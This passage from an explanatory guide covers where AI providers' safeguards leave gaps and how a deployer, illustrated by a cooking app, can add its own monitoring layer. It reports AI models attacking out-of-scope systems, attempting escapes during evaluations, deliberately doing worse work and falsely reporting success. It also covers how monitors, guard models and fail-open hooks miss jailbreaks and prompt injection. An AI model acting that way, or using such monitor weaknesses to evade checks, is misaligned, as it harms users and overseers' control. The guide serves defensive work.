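OpenAI similarly says its own production safeguards would have flagged the hacking tasks as unsafe, and that auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. It also reports that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software of its coding product cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to under 1% of the baseline rate. METR did not check these claims. OpenAI adds that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It now also expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, a rule that may matter more than the monitoring, given what happened on 27 June.

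Anthropic has built a live monitor for evaluations that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in past incidents. But it built the monitor with those incidents in mind, so new kinds of misconduct will be a harder test.

### Work done badly on purpose

A model can also cause harm by doing less than it could. For example, a coding assistant might deliberately write poor code for one kind of project without telling the user. If it openly refused, the user could at least look for another tool.

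Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants in an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Two Claude models frequently refused to take part in the research, but they did so openly.

A poor answer contains nothing harmful for a classifier to find, and a single failure is almost no evidence of intent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant completes 50% of its coding tasks when it is trying and 40% when it is holding back. Only a comparison over many matched tasks can separate the two. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the standard formula gives the number of tasks needed on each subject:

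*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.10² ≈ 384

A real test would probably need more tasks, because similar tasks tend to succeed or fail together. A provider can run a comparison that large, but few deployers could, and a deployer would first have to suspect which subject was affected.

Deployers also can't easily tell whether a model's behavior comes from its own choice or from the provider's policy. If Anthropic had kept its plan to silently weaken Fable 5's answers, a researcher would have received the same kind of disappointing code as from a model that chose to do worse work.

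### Traffic with fewer classifiers or none

Some organisations get a model with fewer safeguards because their work needs it. For example, Anthropic's Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 without Fable 5's classifiers, including those for cyber misuse, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Vetting partners reduces the risk of deliberate misuse, but not the risk that the model itself acts harmfully. In Anthropic's simulated version of the capture-the-flag incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing safety practices for the Glasswing partners.

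Less capable models also get lighter protection because providers expect them to do less damage. That reasoning is sound for the worst harms, but nearly all the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report involved models below the Fable and Mythos class. Providers can also change the threshold for stronger protection. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

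AI companies often run their most capable models internally with the fewest classifiers. An internal research model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. The contractor chats went without biological classifiers for eleven months, a total of 133 million exchanges. Zvi Mowshowitz also lists a case from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic says it has since extended offline monitoring to most internal use of agents. OpenAI aims to monitor the reasoning of every model it connects to tools.

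Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without sending requests through a provider. If an attacker does this, nobody can close their account or retrain a classifier to stop them. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, will "soon" match the abilities its agents showed. The main protection against those models is the security of the systems they attack.

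### What Anthropic claims about use by customers

Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. AISI likewise has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Both statements are plausible, but a lack of reports from customers is weak evidence for them. Anthropic found its own incidents months after they happened, by searching transcripts it had kept, and a customer with zero data retention may have no transcripts to search.

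According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in its August Risk Report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. For use outside the company, Anthropic judges catastrophic harm from such models to be only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". That judgement doesn't cover smaller harms, so it offers little reassurance to a business that loses its customer records to an overeager agent.

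The table sets out who is placed to notice each kind of harm and who can do something about it.

| Gap | Who could see it | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Harms outside the blocking rules | The provider, in stored traffic; the victims | The provider, by closing accounts; the deployer, by adding its own rules |
| Missing facts, such as authorisation | The deployer and the owner of the target | The deployer, by stating the scope and limiting access |
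| Work divided among providers | Each provider in part; perhaps the site where the parts meet | Providers that share intelligence; that site |
| Misconduct on a harmless task | The deployer, in its own systems; the provider, if it monitors actions | The deployer, through permissions; the provider, by blocking actions live |
| Work done badly on purpose | Anyone who can grade many matched tasks | The provider, by retraining; the deployer, by checking results or changing models |
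| Trusted-access models | The partner; the provider, in stored traffic | Both |
| Models with lighter protection | The provider, in stored traffic; the deployer | The provider, by widening coverage; the deployer, by adding checks |
| A provider's internal use | The provider, and any auditor it admits | The provider |
| Open-weight models | Whoever runs the model; the targets of an attack | Whoever runs the model; the targets, through their own security |

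## Building a layer on top of the provider's safeguards

A deployer can close some of these gaps itself, because it knows its users and can inspect its own systems. The steps below apply whether the deployer builds its own checks or an outside vendor builds them. The examples again use the cooking app whose assistant can order groceries.

### Step one: list every model and route

The safeguards on a model depend on how the company buys access and which retention setting it uses. The company should therefore list every model in use, including the ones its programmers work with, the ones in test projects and any fallback models. An invented list for the cooking company might look like this:

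| Use | Model and route | Who stores the exchanges | Provider's checks | Who receives a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe assistant | Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's API | Anthropic, for 30 days | Live classifiers and offline monitoring | Anthropic |
| Programmers' agent | Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, through Amazon Bedrock | AWS, for up to 30 days | Live classifiers and offline monitoring | AWS |
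| Sorting customers' emails | An OpenAI model with zero data retention | Nobody, with a few exceptions | Live checks on one exchange at a time | OpenAI |
| Tagging photos of food | An open-weight model on the company's own server | The company, if it keeps logs | None | Nobody, until the company builds something |

Retention settings are easy to get wrong. According to Anthropic, Claude Code follows the retention setting of the workspace it runs in, or of the cloud account if the programmer uses cloud credentials. Logging in differently on the same laptop can therefore change the retention terms. On Microsoft Foundry, the setting covers a whole Azure subscription, so a customer with zero data retention needs a second subscription to use Covered Models.

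OpenAI lets customers give a project a different data retention setting from the organisation's, so someone has to check each project. Some features, such as stored conversations and batch jobs, keep data even under zero data retention. OpenAI can also make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer after written notice, and whoever receives the notice should update the list. Under one of the replacement settings, OpenAI staff may read exchanges that its classifiers flag. OpenAI's documentation now also lists zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as a setting and refers to a technical white paper, so the system seems to have progressed beyond the August preview.

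### Step two: plan for blocks

For every refusal, the company's software should record the category, the explanation, the model requested, the model that answered, and anything an agent had already done. The software should not depend on the category or the explanation, because Anthropic warns that the category can be empty and the wording of the explanation can change.

Refusals can be easy to miss. In a batch job, Anthropic marks a refused item as "succeeded". In Managed Agents, a refused turn leaves the session idle, and the stop reason may be the same as for a turn that ended normally. The model may also decline in ordinary text with no marker, so the company building the layer has to read a sample of answers to find those cases.

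Some refusals come from the deployer's own prompts. Many agent templates tell the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, or to fill in a field called "reasoning". Anthropic's classifiers may treat this as an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. Since that category has no recommended fallback, the deployer should change the prompt to ask for a short explanation of the answer instead.

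Anthropic suggests comparing the number of refusals with the number of answers from a fallback model and raising an alert when a gap appears. Suppose the recipe assistant gets 200 refusals in a day and a fallback model answers 185 of those requests, leaving 15 users without an answer. A conversation usually stays on the weaker fallback model for about an hour, so that model might also answer 60 later messages that were never refused. Counting those too would give 245 fallback answers against 200 refusals, which would hide the 15 failures. To exclude the 60, the software can check the record of attempts that comes with each response and count only the fallback answers for which the requested model was tried first.

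An agent that loses its model halfway through a job is a bigger problem than an unanswered question. Suppose the cooking assistant has taken an old item out of the basket and is about to add the new one when a classifier stops it. The company has to decide in advance whether its software should undo the first change, let a weaker model finish, or ask the user. A few precautions make any of these safer:

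- The software should run no tool call until the response that contains it is complete. When a streamed answer switches models midway, the fallback model receives the text written so far but not the tool calls, so it may place the same order again.
- Each order should carry a unique number, so that the shop ignores a repeat.
- A fallback model may need narrower permissions. The company might let it read the basket but not pay, unless it has tested that model on the whole task.
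- Agents that hand work to other agents need a fallback for each one, because the setting does not carry over. They also need a limit on retries for each request, since one turn can produce several refusals.

Anthropic tells deployers to remove or rephrase the message that triggered a refusal, or to clear the conversation. Restarting the agent automatically this way is reasonable when a recipe website has set off the classifier, but it would be a mistake if the user was asking for something dangerous, because the agent would carry on with the same task. So the company might restart automatically once and send a second refusal in the same task to a person.

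### Step three: staff the alerts

When flags go to the customer, the customer has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security points out. The reviewers need access to the customer's logs and, in a law firm or a bank, may also need clearance to read them. An alert about an employee should never go only to that employee or to someone who reports to them.

The hours when a team reviews alerts matter as much as the number of alerts. If a team checks the queue only on weekdays from nine to five, an alert that arrives just after five on Friday waits 64 hours, while some of the attacks that Anthropic described took three hours. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time people, even before holidays. Most companies will do better with a person on call and a few automatic first steps. Suspending an API key after an alert about stolen credentials is a good first step to automate,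 because the company can restore the key within minutes if the alert was false.

The cooking company's main product probably won't qualify for these arrangements, so Anthropic will review its flagged exchanges and may write to the account holder. The company should make sure someone reads those messages. It should also be able to trace a flagged exchange to one user and suspend that user before Anthropic has to consider closing the account that all the other users depend on.

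### Step four: check what only the deployer can check

The deployer can limit what an agent can do, whatever the conversation contains. If the assistant's login to the grocery system doesn't allow it to cancel orders, it can't cancel one even if a clever prompt tricks it or it makes a mistake. The deployer can also cap how much the assistant adds each week, require the user to confirm any removal, and hold unusually large orders for an hour so that someone can reverse them.

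The software should then check the effect of each action in its own records rather than rely on the agent's report. For example, when a user asks the agent to add flour to a grocery order, the software can compare the order before and after. If flour was added and nothing else changed, the action was correct. If the rest of the week's groceries are gone, the software can restore them, even if the agent reported success. This comparison takes a few lines of code and would catch a failure that the provider's checks would probably miss.

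This layer should also enforce business rules, since a provider has no reason to know that the app must not sell wine to under-age users or recommend raw honey for babies. Anthropic suggests that deployers limit users to a set of prompts or Claude to a fixed body of material, and set up their own human review. Fixed prompts would suit a recipe finder but would make a general assistant much less useful. Anthropic also offers a free moderation tool for detecting harmful prompts.

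An outside vendor can place some of these checks in the path of the request. CrowdStrike's *Claude Code Collector* describes a tool that intercepts a programming agent's prompts and tool calls, and a service that can allow, block or alter them. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* describes a newer option, in beta for Claude Enterprise customers, that runs on Anthropic's side. Anthropic sends each prompt and its context to a security server that the customer chooses, and waits for permission before the model starts. It also sends tool results to be checked before the model receives them. This can stop malicious instructions on a web page from reaching the model, but the tool has already run by then, so if it cancelled an order, the check cannot undo that.

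Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks* lists settings that can quietly remove the protection. By default, Anthropic waits up to five seconds for the security server's verdict and lets the request through unchecked if none arrives. If the server keeps failing, Anthropic stops contacting it, and under the default setting every request passes. The activity log records the shutdown but not the individual requests. Ten minutes later, Anthropic begins testing whether the server has recovered, but only if nobody has changed the settings in the meantime, so an administrator who changes them while fixing the server has to switch enforcement back on by hand.

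The alternative setting blocks every request when the server fails. That makes sense for an agent that can move money, but it also means an outage would stop everyone's work. A company can also use a shadow mode, which blocks nothing, to find out how many employees its rules would interrupt.

### What an outside layer lacks

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware has access to everything inside it, and could even train a probe on its activations. With a provider's model, an outside layer has much less to work with:

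- It does not receive the model's activations, so it cannot use the cheapest kind of check.
- It does not receive the provider's scores or thresholds. An exchange that passed easily and one that only just passed look the same.
- It often lacks the full reasoning. Anthropic offers a summary, which may leave out the one remark that reveals a problem.
- It has no other customers' traffic, so it cannot tell that an attack on one company is part of a wider campaign.
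- It may get no notice when a classifier changes. Anthropic does not publish which fallback model each category leads to, and it may change that too.

An outside vendor may not receive the conversations. Security products can't collect prompts or answers through Anthropic's Compliance API for the Claude Platform, the service that developers build on. A vendor that wants to monitor the cooking app has to route the app's requests through its own system or get the logs from the company that runs the app.

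An outside layer can't read the model's internal activations as a probe does, so it makes sense to build it around information that the provider lacks, such as order records and user accounts. A second model that reads the same text can still be useful, but it duplicates what the provider does best.

### Choosing a monitor

If the company does want a second model to read the text, it can buy a specialised guard, a smaller model or service built for the purpose, or ask a general model whether an exchange is harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a benchmark from 2025 called BELLS, favoured the general models. GPT-4, with a one-line instruction, caught about 87% of harmful requests, whether someone asked plainly or wrapped the request in a jailbreak, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. LLM Guard, a specialised product, caught about 80% of the wrapped requests but only 0.2%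 of the plain ones. (The summary table has those two columns the other way round, but the text and the results by category support this reading.)

The products recognised the form of a jailbreak but not the harm inside it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the accompanying post, adds that these systems flagged anything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. The comparison was hard on LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which were built to detect jailbreaks and not harmful subjects in general. The researchers defended the choice on the grounds that a real filter meets every kind of threat. That is fair for a buyer who wants one product for everything, but less so for one who would combine two.

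A larger test the next year gave different results. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers and ran most specialised guards only on the task they were built for. Mariaccia also worked on the earlier benchmark, and none of the three researchers sells guards. The table shows some of the stronger results. In it, "content moderation" means judging plain requests.

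| Task | System | Type | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| Content moderation | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5-mini | General | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 |
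| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 |
| Prompt injection | gpt-oss-120b | General | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 |

On plain requests, the best specialised guards now match the general models and answer faster. On jailbreaks, general models are the better choice, because every specialised detector wrongly flagged more than a quarter of harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. On prompt injection, two specialised products lead by a wide margin, though Waibl and colleagues had asked the general models to look for harm rather than injected instructions. The 2025 finding therefore still holds for jailbreaks, but no longer for all types of input.

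The cooking app's users rarely write in jailbreak form, so the 81.9% overstates how often Lakera Guard would wrongly flag them. But at its default setting it also flagged 20.3% of ordinary harmless requests, which would be far too many if the app blocked whatever was flagged. Qwen3Guard's perfect score came from only 300 harmless requests. A guard that flags none of 300 could still have a true false-alarm rate of 1%, or 100 false alarms a day on 10,000 exchanges.

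Paying for a newer model does not always mean catching more harmful requests. GPT-5.4 caught about four percentage points fewer jailbreaks than GPT-5.2, though it also raised fewer false alarms. A model with a high average can also be weak in areas that may matter to a particular product. GPT-5.2 caught 89.5% of plain harmful requests overall but 66.6% of those about self-harm, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about half of those that threatened someone's privacy.

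Neither benchmark covers conversations with several turns, agents that use tools, or real traffic, so both are of limited use to a company choosing a guard for an agent. The company can use the results to draw up a shortlist, but should then run the candidates on its own logs.

### When the provider blocks the monitor

A company's monitor has to process the most harmful text in the company's traffic. If the monitor runs on a provider's API, the provider's classifiers also check that text, and they may block the monitor's requests as they would an attacker's.

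In tests by Waibl and colleagues on jailbreak and prompt-injection sets, Anthropic's classifiers stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 3,968 of 21,277 prompts (almost a fifth), and the monitor returned an empty reply. Of those prompts, 3,702 were harmful. A company whose software treated an empty reply as "nothing found" would have let through 21% of the harmful prompts in the test, including many that Anthropic's classifiers had just identified as harmful.

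Waibl and colleagues counted each block as a verdict of "harmful". That worked well in a test where more than four-fifths of the prompts were harmful, but the classifiers also blocked 266 harmless prompts, about 7% of the harmless ones in the test. Ordinary traffic contains so few harmful prompts that most blocks there could be false. The safest rule is to give the monitor a third possible result, "no verdict", and send those cases to a second monitor elsewhere or to a person.

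The second monitor could be an open guard model on the company's own server, where no provider's classifiers would apply. Qwen3Guard returned a verdict on every plain request in the test. But open models can also refuse to judge prompts. The small gpt-oss-20b gave written refusals for 4,827 of the 21,277 prompts. Those refusals and other failures left a quarter of the prompts without a readable verdict.

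If the company turns on automatic fallback for its monitor, a weaker model will judge the most suspicious exchanges without anyone noticing. The monitor also sends harmful text from the company's own account, which the provider could mistake for further misuse. It is sensible to run the monitor in a separate workspace, tell the provider what it is for, and ask about an exemption.

### How much two layers overlap

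Suppose that 1,000 harmful exchanges reach the cooking app in a year and that the provider's safeguards miss 50 of them. The company adds a monitor that misses 10% of harmful exchanges. If the monitor's mistakes are independent of the provider's, five of the 50 get through.

Both checks may instead struggle with the same well-disguised requests. If the monitor misses 60% of what the provider missed, 30 get through. Its overall miss rate can still be 10%:

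| | Provider catches | Provider misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor catches | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Monitor misses | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The vendor would advertise this monitor as catching 90%, and that would be true. But of the 50 exchanges the company bought it for, it catches 20. The number that matters is

harm that gets through = harm the provider misses × share of that harm the monitor also misses

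Live traffic gives a misleading estimate of this. The company can count what the provider blocked, what the monitor flagged and what both caught, but not what both missed. A common method estimates the total from two such counts by assuming that the checks are independent:

950 × 900 / 880 ≈ 972

The two checks together caught 970 harmful exchanges. The method estimates that they missed about two, but they actually missed 30. The more the checks share their mistakes, the lower this estimate becomes.

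To measure the overlap properly, the company needs test requests that it already knows are harmful. With the provider's written permission, it sends these through the whole system, records which ones the provider stops, and runs the monitor on all of them. It then fills in the four inner cells of a separate table for each kind of harm, because the provider's classifiers cover only some subjects. On other subjects, the provider may miss nearly everything, in which case the combined miss rate is close to the monitor's ordinary miss rate.

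The test has to be fairly large. To estimate a 60% overlap to within ten percentage points, the company needs about

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92

requests that the provider missed. If the provider misses 5%, that means about 1,840 harmful requests in all. Rewording the same few requests hundreds of times is not enough, because versions of one request tend to succeed or fail together. Waibl and colleagues built 5,507 attacks from 620 harmful requests and widened their margins of error for this reason. A company that can't run such a test can at least check, after every real incident, whether the monitor would have flagged what the provider missed.

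There is little published evidence on overlap between commercial layers. BELLS tested a majority vote of three general models on 100 prompts, and the vote caught 94%, compared with 90% for the best model alone. If three models each missed 10% independently, a majority vote would miss only 2.8%, not 6%. But the other two models were weaker than the best one and the test was very small, so the result is only a hint that the models missed some of the same prompts. Waibl and colleagues found a clearer case, in which 17 of 19 systems missed more than half of the attacks that used one way of disguising text. Adding a second monitor from that list would rarely have helped against those attacks.

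A company can reduce how many failures its monitor shares with the provider's safeguards by choosing one from a different developer. Anthropic got a similar benefit from pairing a probe with a text classifier. Adding a check that uses different information should help more. For example, a spending limit doesn't depend on how innocent a request sounds, so it will often work when both text checks fail.

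### Regular checks and a written division of duties

A layer's performance can change over a few months even if the company using it changes nothing. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a run from about six months earlier. Lakera Guard's catch rate on answers had risen by 7.8 points, and its false alarm rate on requests had risen from 16.0% to 20.3%, probably because the vendor had updated it. GPT-5.2's catch rate on requests had fallen by 4.3 points, although the model's name was the same, and they could not identify the cause.

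The company should therefore keep a fixed set of harmless test cases and run it whenever it changes models. It should also run the set on a schedule, because a provider can change its classifiers without changing the model's name. Anthropic's August change to its biology classifier, for example, altered how often Fable 5 answered. For the cooking app, the set should include harmless questions close to restricted subjects, such as how long to boil kidney beans to destroy their toxin, or how to store garlic oil without risking botulism. If none of 300 such questions is blocked, the true block rate is probably below 1%. If 15 of them are blocked a month later, something has changed, and the company can ask the provider about it before users complain.

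Drills test the people as well as the software. The company can put a fake alert about a stolen key into its queue on a Saturday night and time how long someone takes to cancel the key. It can also switch off its security server during a quiet hour and check whether its choice to stop requests or let them pass takes effect. The status page isn't enough for this check. Anthropic warns that the page shows zero failures when it can't read the counters.

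The company should also write down who does what. A deployer may assume that the provider handles abuse by end users, but OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention, or with a related setting that keeps their content out of its abuse logs, responsible for their users' conduct. They also have to meet any legal duties to moderate and report content. A split for the cooking company might read:

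| Duty | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Run classifiers on each route in the inventory, and confirm this in writing | Provider |
| Give notice of changes to classifiers and fallback models | Provider, if it agrees to |
| Review flags about serious misuse | Whoever the inventory names for that route |
| Cancel stolen keys and suspend users | Deployer |
| Limit the agent's permissions and check its effects | Deployer |
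| Keep the outside monitor running, and report outages and updates | Vendor |
| Report crimes and notify the people affected | Deployer or provider, as the law and the contract require |

A large bank can negotiate these points. A small company usually has to accept the provider's standard terms, but it can still save a dated copy and list every duty the terms don't assign to anyone. The second row is the most likely to stay empty, which is another reason to keep running the harmless test cases.
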